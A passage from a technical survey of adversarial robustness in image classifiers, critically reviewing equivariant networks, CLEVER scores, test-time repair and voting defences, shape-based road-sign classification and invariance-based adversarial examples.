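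These percentages also understate what an attacker can do, because an attacker needs only one version of an image that fools the network. With shifts in whole pixels and rotations in steps of one degree, each image has 7 × 7 × 21 = 1,029 versions, so an average success rate of 3.4% means that about 35 of them fool the network.

The CIFAR-10 rates are strangely high for such small changes. Dumont and colleagues found that the ordinary network resisted the combined attack on every bird picture, and suggested that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds. A network that classified almost every transformed picture as a bird would produce the same result. With ten classes of equal size, the attack would then succeed about 90% of the time, close to the 88.4% in the table. The G-CNN's advantage on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect odd behaviour in the ordinary network used for comparison.

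The equivariant networks gained no significant robustness to pixel perturbations. FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, fooled them in almost all cases. Dumont and colleagues give no accuracies or perturbation sizes for these attacks, so the result is hard to compare with later ones. It is consistent with the earlier example in the plane, where rotational symmetry did not protect against short moves off the orbit. Kamath and colleagues later measured a trade-off between robustness to spatial transformations and robustness to pixel perturbations.

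### Equal gradients along an orbit

Longwei Wang and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (NeurIPS 2025). They claim, based on both theory and experiments, that rotation- and scale-equivariant layers protect against FGSM and PGD attacks without adversarial training.

The theory concerns the margin m(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x), the lead of the predicted class c over another class j. An attacker has to bring some margin down to zero, and the gradient ∇m determines how fast a small perturbation can do so. If the classifier is invariant under a rotation R, then m(Rx) = m(x). Differentiating both sides gives

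∇m(Rx) = R∇m(x)

A quarter turn only rearranges the entries of the gradient, so the gradient has the same size at x and at Rx in every norm used here. Wang and colleagues state this result for any transformation that preserves the norm. In their proof, they also allow the class scores to change sign under the transformation, but the equality can fail in that case. It holds for an ordinary classifier, whose scores stay the same when the image turns.

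However, equal gradients can all be large, and every rotated copy of an image can have the same small safety margin. For example, a classifier of 2 × 2 images with pixels a, b, c and d could have the margin 1,000(a + b + c + d − 2). Quarter turns only reorder the pixels, which doesn't change their sum, so the margin is exactly invariant under them. For the image (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.14), the margin is 40 and every entry of the gradient is 1,000. Lowering each pixel by slightly more than 0.01 changes the label.

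Wang and colleagues' proof then equates the largest gradient within a distance r of the orbit with the gradient at x itself, which symmetry does not justify. A point slightly off the orbit may have a much larger gradient, and symmetry then guarantees an equally large one near every other rotated copy of x.

Their other theorem splits a perturbation into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. They claim that the gradient changes far more under the perpendicular part. But the group they build in has only four rotations, so an image's orbit is four isolated points. No direction runs along it, and every small perturbation counts as perpendicular. Even if the group contained rotations by every angle, the orbit of a CIFAR-10 image would be a curve, with one direction along it and 3,071 perpendicular to it.

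The inequality can also hold in the opposite direction. For example, distance from the origin in the plane is invariant under every rotation, and its gradient is a vector of length 1 pointing outwards. Moving straight outwards leaves the gradient unchanged, but moving 0.1 along the unit circle turns it, which changes it by about 0.1. Wang and colleagues treat gradients of equal length as equal in their proof, but an invariant function's gradient rotates with the input.

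A weaker statement holds for continuous symmetries. Since the margin is constant along the orbit, its gradient has no component in that direction. An attacker who follows the gradient under an ℓ2 budget therefore takes a first step perpendicular to the orbit, and the symmetry does not block that step. Wang and colleagues describe equivariant networks as "remaining susceptible to orthogonal, adversarial" perturbations, although a few sentences later they credit the symmetry with reducing sensitivity to them.

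They also argue that averaging over an orbit smooths the gradient, which is partly right. If an ordinary network's outputs are averaged over the four rotations of each image, the new gradient is the mean of four gradients, each turned back to the original orientation. It cannot be longer than their average length, and the four partly cancel where they point in different directions. But averaging can also shrink the margin, and the difficulty of an attack depends on the ratio of the margin to the gradient's length. A group-convolutional network is also not an average of ordinary networks. Its weights are learned from scratch, and equivariance does not keep them small.

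Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their equal-gradient theorem does not apply to scaling, because resizing changes the norm. They instead rely on averaging over scales, which they compare to a filter that removes sharp variations.

### Why a CLEVER score is an estimate

Wang and colleagues say their networks have tighter certified bounds under CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). The score starts from a sound inequality. If ‖∇m‖ never exceeds L within a distance r of the image, then no perturbation shorter than both m(x)/L and r can bring the margin to zero. The gradient norm must be dual to the norm of the perturbation budget, so for an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. In the 2 × 2 example this sum is 4,000, so the bound is 40/4,000 = 0.01, exactly the distance to the boundary.

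L is hard to determine for a deep network, so CLEVER estimates it. It computes gradients at randomly sampled points near the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest one. The sample can miss a steep gradient confined to a small region. For example, a margin of 2 and an estimated maximum of 10 give a score of 0.2, but if the true maximum is 100, the inequality guarantees only 0.02.

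The error can be much worse when a defence obscures its gradients. Thermometer encoding, described in the previous section, makes the gradient zero at almost every point. Sampled gradients would then suggest a very large safe distance, even though adversarial images are close by. A high CLEVER score can therefore result from the same missing gradients that make PGD fail.

A certificate needs a proven upper bound on L, or some other proof that covers every perturbation in the budget. Sharing one gradient norm among four rotated images does not provide such a bound for any of them. Wang and colleagues' experiments measure accuracy under attack rather than CLEVER scores, so they do not show whether the scores improved. *Equivariance Robustness* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) presents provable robustness for tasks with built-in symmetries.

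### Accuracy under FGSM and PGD

Wang and colleagues trained plain and equivariant networks with 4 and 10 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. In their fully equivariant networks every convolution respects the quarter turns. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the plain-network figures from the conference slides:

| Network | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | PGD, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.10 | PGD, ε = 0.10 |
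|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 4 layers | 29.3% | 3.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Equivariant, 4 layers | 65.7% | 52.2% | 47.1% | 15.9% | 38.0% | 7.0% |
| Plain, 10 layers | 33.2% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 0.1% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Equivariant, 10 layers | 73.0% | 65.0% | 60.2% | 37.8% | 44.9% | 12.5% |

Under PGD at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual budget of 0.031, the 10-layer equivariant network kept 64.96% accuracy, compared with 11.0% for the plain network. At ε = 0.03, the equivariant network still kept 52.37%. These are large gains for networks trained without adversarial images.

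The theory does not explain these results well. Wang and colleagues attribute the deeper network's advantage to symmetry that compounds from layer to layer, and say that plain networks often become more vulnerable with depth. Yet their plain network also improved with depth under PGD at ε = 0.01, from 3.0% to 11.0%. The equal-gradient theorem applies to both the 4-layer and 10-layer networks, and does not imply that either has smaller gradients.

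Their mixed networks test more directly whether the gain depends on symmetry throughout the network. These replace the first convolutional layer with parallel branches, one ordinary, one rotation-equivariant and, in the larger version, one scale-equivariant. The network then joins the branches' features and processes them with ordinary convolutions. Since those later layers are not rotation-equivariant, the whole network generally does not meet the theorem's conditions. With 10 layers and all three branches, it still kept 75.08% accuracy under FGSM and 64.82% under PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. These results are practically the same as the fully equivariant network's, so the gain cannot come from symmetry throughout the network.

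On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues tested the branches separately and together under PGD at ε = 0.01. Accuracy was 2.49% for the plain network, 21.34% with a scale branch, 24.72% with a rotation branch and 29.62% with both. At ε = 0.04, accuracy with both fell to 6.04%. The parallel branches clearly raised accuracy, but the test lacked a control network with extra ordinary branches of the same total size. Without that control, it is hard to separate the benefit of symmetry from the benefit of a wider first layer.

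How the network combines the branches seems to matter a great deal. Two other versions, one that added the same three branches together with learned weights and one that applied the equivariant layers one after another, kept less than 15% accuracy under FGSM at the larger budgets and almost none under PGD. A learned weighted sum is close to the averaging that Wang and colleagues recommend in their smoothing argument, but it protected the network much less than concatenating the features did.

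They also illustrate robustness with two images, reporting the largest perturbation of each that left the label unchanged. These were 0.16 and 0.05 for the plain network and 0.44 and 0.15 for the network with parallel branches. However, an attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a network can withstand a large change in one direction but fail after a tiny change in another.

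### Corrupted images and stronger attacks

A further experiment attacked images from CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of damage such as blur, fog and noise. Averaged over all of them, the accuracies were:

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| Rotation branch | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% | 0.23% |
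| Rotation and scale branches | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Rotation and scale, learned weights | 3.01% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Equivariant layers in sequence | 2.76% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The rotation branch did best, but the practical difference is small, since it classified about one image in 430 correctly at ε = 0.04. The network with both rotation and scale branches did best of the five on undamaged images, but under attack it did worse than the plain network.

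This result fits poorly with the others. The 10-layer version of that network scored 64.82% on undamaged CIFAR-10 images under PGD at ε = 0.01, but a network of the same design scored 2.95% on damaged images under attack. Even with changes in brightness, a mild form of damage, it scored only 8.38%. The plain network's 7.28% on damaged images is close to its scores on undamaged ones. Wang and colleagues do not say which attack or depth they used for the damaged images, so a stronger attack or a shallower network may explain part of the gap. PGD may also have missed many adversarial images in the main experiment. If the protection is real, ordinary changes in image quality seem to remove most of it.

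Wang and colleagues name only FGSM and PGD as attacks. They do not report AutoAttack results or the number of steps and restarts PGD used, which affect its strength. However, PGD beat FGSM in every row of the CIFAR-10 table, and doing worse than FGSM would have been the clearest sign that PGD was stuck. Group convolutions also contain no operations or randomness that would destroy the gradient.

PGD can still stall on a perfectly smooth network. If the correct class leads by a large number of logits, the computer rounds its probability to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss to 0. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 can cause this without changing any label. One of the attacks in AutoAttack, as listed in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), uses as its loss a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when every logit is multiplied by the same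 number. There is no evidence that rounding inflated Wang and colleagues' figures, but AutoAttack would have been an easy way to check. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses AutoAttack to avoid mistaking hidden gradients for a benefit of the architecture.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare the 10-layer equivariant network with a plain network that they trained on PGD examples. Under PGD, the adversarially trained plain network was more accurate at ε = 0.01 (67.0% against 64.96%), 0.02 (60.4% against 58.87%), 0.03 (54.0% against 52.37%) and 0.05 (42.1% against 37.80%). Under FGSM, the equivariant network was slightly behind at 0.01 but ahead at 0.03 and 0.05. Near parity would still be useful if the equivariant network took less computation to train. According to the slides, it needs a fraction of the computation, but the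 paper's limitations section notes that the computation required by group convolutions has not been quantified. Wang and colleagues call the two methods complementary but did not test an equivariant network with adversarial training, which would show whether they are.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that several fast forms of adversarial training gave an 18-layer network between 40% and 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The equivariant network's 52.37% at almost the same budget is higher, but the comparison is rough because that figure comes from a weaker attack on a different architecture. If the equivariant network kept that accuracy under AutoAttack, a network without adversarial training would have outperformed several methods designed for robustness. PGD with unstated settings is weak evidence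 for such a remarkable result.

### Other equivariant models

A later experiment lends some support to Dumont and colleagues' finding. *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) tested a rotation-equivariant model designed for quantum computers on datasets that included MNIST and CIFAR. PGD perturbations built against a simple substitute model transferred well to the equivariant model, so the attacker did not need the equivariant model's gradients. Adversarial training on these perturbations helped much less against perturbations built on stronger substitutes. The model differs too much from an ordinary image classifier for this result to refute Wang and colleagues' figures, but its rotational symmetry did not block a fairly weak form of attack.

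Rotation is a more natural symmetry for point clouds, which describe a solid object as a list of points in space. *Vector Neurons* (Litany, Duan and colleagues, 2021) replaces each neuron's single number with a three-dimensional vector. A layer then holds a matrix V with one vector in each row (*Correspondence-Free Point Cloud Registration with SO(3)-Equivariant Implicit Shape Representations*, 2021). Rotating the object by R turns V into VR. A linear layer multiplies V from the left by its weights W, and since W(VR) = (WV)R, its output rotates too. The activation function compares each vector with a direction that the network computes from the same features. Both rotate together, so the angle between them stays fixed. Unlike group convolution on pixels, this method covers every angle exactly. Litany and colleagues built it to recognise objects in any pose, not to resist attacks, and the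 equal-gradient argument applies to it with the same limits.

Adversarial tests of point-cloud classifiers have mostly involved a different symmetry, invariance to the order of the points. That order carries no meaning, so networks such as PointNet process each point separately and then take the maximum over the results, which makes the output exactly invariant to reordering. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) found that white-box and black-box attacks both work on undefended networks of this kind, although these networks were easier to defend than image classifiers. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) then defeated the leading defences with adaptive attacks.

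The same study replaced PointNet's maximum with a learned operation, DeepSym, that also ignores the order of the points. With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by 28.5 percentage points to 47.0%. Both versions have the same invariance, so the gain came from how the network combines the points.

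## Checking symmetric copies and object shape at test time

A defender who cannot redesign a network can still change how images are processed at test time. They can classify altered copies of the image, adjust the image until it regains a property that attacks tend to disturb, or rule out labels that conflict with a known fact about the object, such as its shape.

### A vote among mirrored and inverted copies

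Ordinary networks sometimes give different labels to a picture and its mirror image. *Symmetry Defense Against CNN Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Lindqvist, 2022) uses this flaw as a defence. The PGD attack tunes a perturbation to the network's response to one arrangement of pixels. Mirroring the image also mirrors the perturbation. A mirrored dog still looks like a dog, but the network may no longer respond to the perturbation as the attacker planned. The simplest version of the defence flips every image left to right and classifies the flipped copy.

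Lindqvist tested this defence on ImageNet with a standard 50-layer network. Flipping barely changed accuracy on clean images, from 77.26% to 77.15%. A 100-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0% without the defence, but with flipping, accuracy was 74.27%. The defence works only if the attacker doesn't know about the flip. An informed attacker perturbs the mirrored image and mirrors the result before submitting it. The defence then flips it back, so the network receives exactly the image the attacker built.

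The defence also works only if the network lacks the symmetry. A group-convolutional network that is exactly invariant under reflection gives an image and its mirror image the same label, right or wrong, so flipping the image doesn't help. Invariance is useful, however, when the attack is itself a symmetry transformation, such as a shift. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) compares shift-invariant ImageNet classifiers with a version that also receives a positional encoding, which marks the location of each part of the image. Keeping the encoding at test time made the classifier substantially more sensitive to attacks that shift the image.

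Lindqvist defends against informed attackers by using four versions of each image: the original, its mirror image, an inverted copy in which each pixel value p becomes 1 − p, and a copy with both changes. The four operations form a group, so an attacker who flips or inverts the images further only produces the same four versions. The defender trains one network on original and inverted images, classifies all four versions, and outputs a label that two of them share.

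| Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network | Vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.26% | 78.30% |
| PGD | 4/255 | 0.00% | 70.68% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 0.00% | 65.26% |
| Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 0.0% | 66.5% |
| Square Attack | 0.05 | 5.3% | 49.0% |
| PGD on all four copies | 16/255 | – | 75.55% |

Lindqvist's "perfect-knowledge" attacker could start from any of the four versions, but the choice made little difference. The attacker could also transform the finished image, which had no effect. Lindqvist also attacked all four versions at once, using PGD to maximise the sum of their losses. The vote was still 75.55% accurate, and Lindqvist concluded that adaptive attacks fail against the defence.

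The number is better evidence that this attack was broken than that the network is robust. The attack lowered clean accuracy by less than three points, at four times the perturbation budget that reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. It also did worse than plain PGD, which an informed attacker could use instead. Lindqvist says the network's inconsistent outputs on symmetric copies mislead the attack. But mirroring and inverting are simple operations with exact gradients, and the inconsistency is part of the function that the attacker differentiates. The vote is much like having four networks classify the same image. Expectation over transformation had already defeated a defence that altered images at random, and four fixed versions should be easier to attack.

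The choice of loss may be part of the problem. Lindqvist states that every PGD attack in the paper aims at a randomly chosen wrong label, but describes the four-copy attack as maximising the losses. Aiming at a label means lowering its loss. If the attack maximised the losses for the chosen label, it made that label less likely, and if it maximised the losses for the true label, the four copies could end up with different wrong labels. A more convincing test would be to pick one wrong label and lower its loss on all four copies. That label would win the vote if three copies received it.

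The Square Attack result gives another reason for doubt. This black-box attack searches at random without gradients. It is weaker than PGD against the ordinary network but did far more damage than PGD to the vote, on a smaller budget, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. The images it found also lie within the 16/255 budget, so the vote's accuracy at that budget is at most about 49%, and a working attack on all four copies would probably push it much lower.

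### Repairing the image before classifying it

An attack on the class label tends to disturb other things that a network computes from the image. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, use this side effect to undo the attack. They train a small extra network on clean images so that two random crops or recolourings of the same picture get similar features, while copies of different pictures get dissimilar ones. The contrastive loss L_s measures how badly an image fails this test, and it needs no class label. Attacks on the classifier turned out to raise L_s as well, so the defence looks for a correction r that lowers it again:

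minimise L_s(x′ + r) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ 2ε

After 40 gradient steps, the original classifier labels the corrected image, x′ + r. The correction r may be twice as large as the attacker's perturbation. On average, it brought the image's features only about 10% closer to those of the clean original, so it doesn't restore the clean image.

Mao and colleagues added the repair to networks that already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the accuracy of one such network rose from 62.30% to 64.64% under PGD, and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack. Both attacks targeted the network without the repair. For an attacker who knows about the repair, they proposed maximising L_c − λL_s, where L_c is the classification loss, so that the perturbed image looks normal to the contrastive test. Raising λ weakened the attack on the classifier more than the repair. They called this a "lose-lose situation"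 for the attacker and used the plain attack in their other experiments.

That objective is stricter than the attacker needs. The perturbed image only has to stay misclassified after the repair, whether or not it passes the contrastive test, so the attacker needs to maximise only L_c(x′ + r(x′)), where r(x′) is the correction the defence will compute.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked the full procedure in this way. They used BPDA to skip the repair when computing gradients, and averaged over the repair's random choices. Under attack, the same network's accuracy was 58.4% with the repair and 59.4% without it, so the defence made the network slightly less robust. It also made it about 400 times slower. They had to use batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence, but attacks transferred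 from the undefended network closely reproduced Mao and colleagues' figures.

Croce and colleagues also explain the surprisingly large gain under AutoAttack. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find a successful attack. The undefended network was already fairly robust, so most of the images passed to the repaired version were clean. When Croce and colleagues instead passed it the most damaging perturbation they had found for each image, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

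Their study covered nine test-time defences, including two others that restore a geometric regularity. Shi and colleagues (2020) adjust the image until the network gives similar class scores to two altered copies of it, an idea similar to Lindqvist's vote. Chen and colleagues (2021) instead correct the activations in each layer to keep them near a low-dimensional surface fitted to clean data.

| Defence | Budget | Original claim | Re-evaluation | Same network, no defence |
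|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 8/255 | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Mao and colleagues | 8/255 | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2/255 | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

In their own evaluation, Shi and colleagues had often found FGSM stronger than PGD, which suggests that PGD was stuck. Croce and colleagues overcame this by averaging gradients over the intermediate images that the repair produces, which pushes the whole sequence towards a wrong label. Chen and colleagues had argued that an attacker who knew about their defence would need to drive its corrections to zero, but Croce and colleagues replied that the network can also be wrong after a non-zero correction. None of the nine defences significantly improved on a good fixed network, and four of them weakened a network that was already robust.

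Mao's later paper, *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2022), replaces the contrastive test with equivariance. Let F(x) be the network's feature map for image x, and let T be a transformation such as a 10-degree turn. The repair looks for a small change to the image that makes the turned image's feature map, once turned back, match the original map:

T⁻¹F(Tx) ≈ F(x)

The comparison applies at every position, so a map of 100 × 100 positions gives 10,000 constraints instead of one for the whole image. The defence uses eight transformations: four resizings, two small rotations, a mirror flip and a colour change.

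For an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the repair raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 32.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 49.3%. The paper reports two adaptive attacks. One adds a weighted equivariance term to the loss, as in the 2021 paper, but the term apparently had no effect, since the ImageNet results match those of plain PGD to a tenth of a point for all five defences. The other attack is more informative. It uses BPDA to pass gradients straight through the repair, and it left 30.4% accuracy, 3.9 points more than the undefended network. Adding random noise to the image gained 1.5 points under the same attack. Croce and colleagues needed the intermediate images as well to break Shi's defence, so a more careful attack might remove the 2.4 points that the repair gained over random noise.

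The repair looks much more powerful on a network without adversarial training. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, it raised the overlap between predicted and true regions under PGD from 1.31 to 30.76 out of 100. However, the overlap on clean images fell from 58.29 to 37.95, and the PGD attack was not adapted to the repair. Shi and colleagues' defence also appeared to protect an undefended network, but it lost almost all of that gain under an adaptive attack.

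Both of Mao's papers also include a theorem that knowing the correct answer to the self-supervised task raises an upper bound on classification accuracy, but a higher bound does not imply higher accuracy. Applying the theorem to the repair is also a problem, because the defender computes the correction from the attacked image without seeing the clean one. The repaired image therefore cannot hold more information about the true class than the attacked image did. A repair can help the classifier use that information better, but the theorem does not show that it will.

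### Road signs sorted by shape

The defender can use a fact about the object, such as its shape, instead of testing how the network responds to a changed image. Stickers may change how a stop sign looks to a camera, but the sign remains an octagon. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a two-stage classifier. A root classifier determines the sign's shape, and a second classifier chooses only among signs of that shape. If only one sign has that shape, the shape determines the label. An attacker who changes only the camera image can no longer make the system classify a stop sign as a round speed-limit sign.

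The root classifier's input is a point cloud from a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser. Chandrasekaran and colleagues spent about 40 hours cropping and labelling German road signs in recorded drives, which gave them 3,138 images with matching point clouds. The root classifier identified the shape correctly 98.01% of the time.

Having fewer possible labels can also enlarge a certificate. The second stage uses randomised smoothing, a method by Cohen and colleagues that classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise and outputs the commonest label. If the top label has probability at least p_A and the runner-up at most p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

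R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a round speed-limit sign gets probability 0.7. If the runner-up is a triangular warning sign with 0.2, R is 0.34. Once the shape rules out triangles, the runner-up might be another round sign with 0.05, and R grows to 0.54. Removing labels in this way can never make the radius smaller.

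The gains in radius were very small. For round signs at σ = 0.25, the average rose from 1.083 to 1.090, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 across images. The gains were presumably small because the runner-up was often already a sign of the same shape. Certified accuracy improved more, from 77.74% to 79.25% for round signs and from 71.60% to 76.45% for triangular ones, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the figure for all signs as comparable to the baseline. When they sorted recordings of speakers by gender before identifying the person, the average radius about doubled, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the groups separate classes the network is likely to confuse.

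All the road-sign results assume that the attacker cannot fool the shape classifier. If that classifier sends a sign to the wrong group, the sign cannot get its correct label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the system is guaranteed to withstand only perturbations that each of its classifiers withstands. They support the assumption about the shape classifier with tests in which large stickers on real signs left the LiDAR readings unchanged.

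Chandrasekaran and colleagues also attacked a shape classifier by altering its point cloud. The attacks succeeded 98.00% of the time when the target shape was a triangle, 91.33% for a circle, 89.33% for an inverted triangle and 32.00% for a diamond. The changes in depth were at most about 1 to 3 centimetres. They argue that such changes would be visible on a real sign, and they exclude attacks on the LiDAR sensor from their threat model. That restriction is reasonable for an attacker who only has stickers, but it means that the protection comes from a second sensor that the attacker is assumed not to tamper with. The octagon is no harder to disguise than any other feature once the attacker can alter the measurements.

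Their single-input experiments did not use the extra sensor. They divided CIFAR-10 into living and non-living things, trained every classifier adversarially, and attacked each stage with PGD. Accuracy was 45.46%, compared with 38.77% for their own single-stage network and 44.72% for a published one. On MNIST, they grouped digits whose features formed clusters, and robust accuracy fell from 87.13% to 84.72% because the smaller set of labels did not make up for giving the attacker an extra stage to attack.

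### Movable shapes and pixel thresholds

Shape can also enter through the network's own features, without a second sensor. Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, proposes "semantic features" that tolerate small changes in an object's position and form. This returns to building invariance into the network, but only for small movements around a learned shape. Each feature consists of a base pattern f, such as a curved stroke, and a set P of allowed adjustments, such as slight rotations, shifts and stretches. If L(p)f is the pattern after adjustment p, the feature's response to an image d is the best match over all of them:

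max over p in P of d · L(p)f / ‖L(p)f‖

A stroke that moves slightly can still match one of the adjusted patterns. Unlike a group convolution, the feature doesn't require an exact symmetry group. The network learns both the pattern and its adjustments.

Satkiewicz built a four-layer network with about 5,000 parameters to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST. The first layer pushes each pixel towards "off", "undecided" or "on". The second detects bright lines in 32 orientations, the third matches eight movable shapes, and the last combines them into a label. Without adversarial training, the network reached about 99.5% accuracy on clean images and 92% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

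The movable shapes contribute little of this robustness. In Satkiewicz's tests with parts of the network removed, the pixel layer raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 86%, and the line detector added about 6 points. Cutting the shapes from eight to two lowered robust accuracy by only about 2 points. The shape layer was easy to fool when applied directly to the image. It mainly makes the network's decisions easy to inspect, since a person can see which stroke it matched and where.

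The pixel layer works because MNIST images are nearly black and white. Its learned thresholds are 0.365 and 0.556. The attack can raise a black pixel from 0 only to 0.3, which is still "off", and lower a white pixel from 1 only to 0.7, which is still "on". It therefore mainly affects the grey pixels at the edges of strokes. The layer smooths its thresholds, so small differences still get through, but it removes most of the perturbation before the network detects any shape. Colour photographs have few pixels so close to the extremes, which is one reason the usual attack budgets for them are much smaller than 0.3.

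Thresholds can also hide gradients, as thermometer encoding did. That is less worrying here because AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Training with random noise was also essential, adding about 62 points.

A larger version of the semantic-feature network, with about 20,000 parameters, was tested on all ten MNIST digits and reached 98% accuracy on clean images and 80% under AutoAttack. Satkiewicz cites a certified accuracy of about 94% for the best provable MNIST defence at the same perturbation budget. That figure is guaranteed for every perturbation within the budget, whereas the network's lower 80% was measured against only one set of attacks.

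## When more invariance makes a classifier less robust

A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. A classifier that is exactly invariant under half turns must give both images the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The attacks described so far change the network's label while the true class stays the same. An input can also change enough to belong to a different class while the network's output stays the same. Defences that add invariance can make this second kind of failure more likely.

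### Different images with identical class scores

Every image classifier gives the same output to many images, and it should, because lighting and background rarely affect the class. This becomes a problem when images with the same output belong to different classes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call such images invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

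Such images are hard to find in an ordinary network, which discards information at many layers. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network F, whose output has as many numbers as its input and corresponds to exactly one image. A few of these numbers, z_s, serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. The design reduces accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, its error rate was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a standard 18-layer network and 24.7% for a 50-layer one.

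To build an example, they took the logits from image A and the ignored numbers from image B, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹( z_s(A), z_n(B) )

The network gives x* exactly the same logits as A for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but x* looks like B. This worked for almost any pair of images. Ordinary networks behave similarly. Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent on a 152-layer network to give images nearly the same logits as images with completely different content. A monitor that uses only an input's logits cannot detect x*, because it computes the same score for x* as for the clean image A.

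The whole picture changes between A and x*, but the output stays the same. Because x* still shows the same thing as B but gets a different label, it is also an ordinary adversarial example without a norm limit, as Jacobsen and colleagues point out. Their construction therefore suggests that such errors occur because the logits depend on too little of the image, but it does not reveal a separate set of errors.

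Jacobsen and colleagues also trained an invertible network to distinguish two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. It classified them perfectly, but they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. This can happen when a classifier uses only some of the coordinates. For example, it could sum the squares of the first 40 and label a point "outer" if the total exceeds 10. For a random point, the total is about 0.4 on the inner sphere and 40 on the outer one, so the label is almost always right. But an attacker can enlarge only the other 60 coordinates of an inner point until it lies on the outer sphere, and the classifier will still label it "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained network ignored up to 60% of the coordinates in this task.

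### Why ordinary training ignores useful features

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Let I(y; x) be the mutual information between label and image, a measure of how much the image reveals about the label. An invertible network loses none of it, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information about the label that the ignored numbers, z_n, contain beyond what is in the logits, z_s. Training with cross-entropy increases only I(y; z_s), so if one feature is enough to predict every training label, the network gains nothing by using the others. The ignored numbers still contained plenty of information about the class, since a classifier trained on z_n alone was more accurate than the one that used the logits.

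Their remedy adds a second classifier trained to predict the label from z_n, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. A further loss term encourages z_s and z_n to be independent. After this training, changing z_n altered a handwritten digit's style but left it recognisable as the same digit.

To measure the benefit, Jacobsen and colleagues added a shortcut to the MNIST training images and removed or scrambled it in the test images. One version added a single pixel whose position gave away the class. The other used a different background texture for each digit. All the networks had training errors below 1%. Their test errors were:

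| Network | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The new loss helped considerably, but the classifier still got a third of the digits wrong in the easier test. In theory, the logits keep all the information about the class after such a change if z_n holds none of it and the change creates no new information there. Evidently, either training did not fully achieve this or the logits held the information in a form the classifier could not use.

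### Perturbation budgets that reach another class

Without a limit on the size of the change, finding an invariance-based example is trivial. Any clean 3 that a network mistakes for an 8 has the same label as a genuine 8. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore apply the same budget, ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, to both failures. They start from an image x that the network f classifies correctly:

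- In a sensitivity-based example, f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that the change is too small to alter the true class.
- In an invariance-based example, f(x*) = f(x), but people give x* a different valid label.

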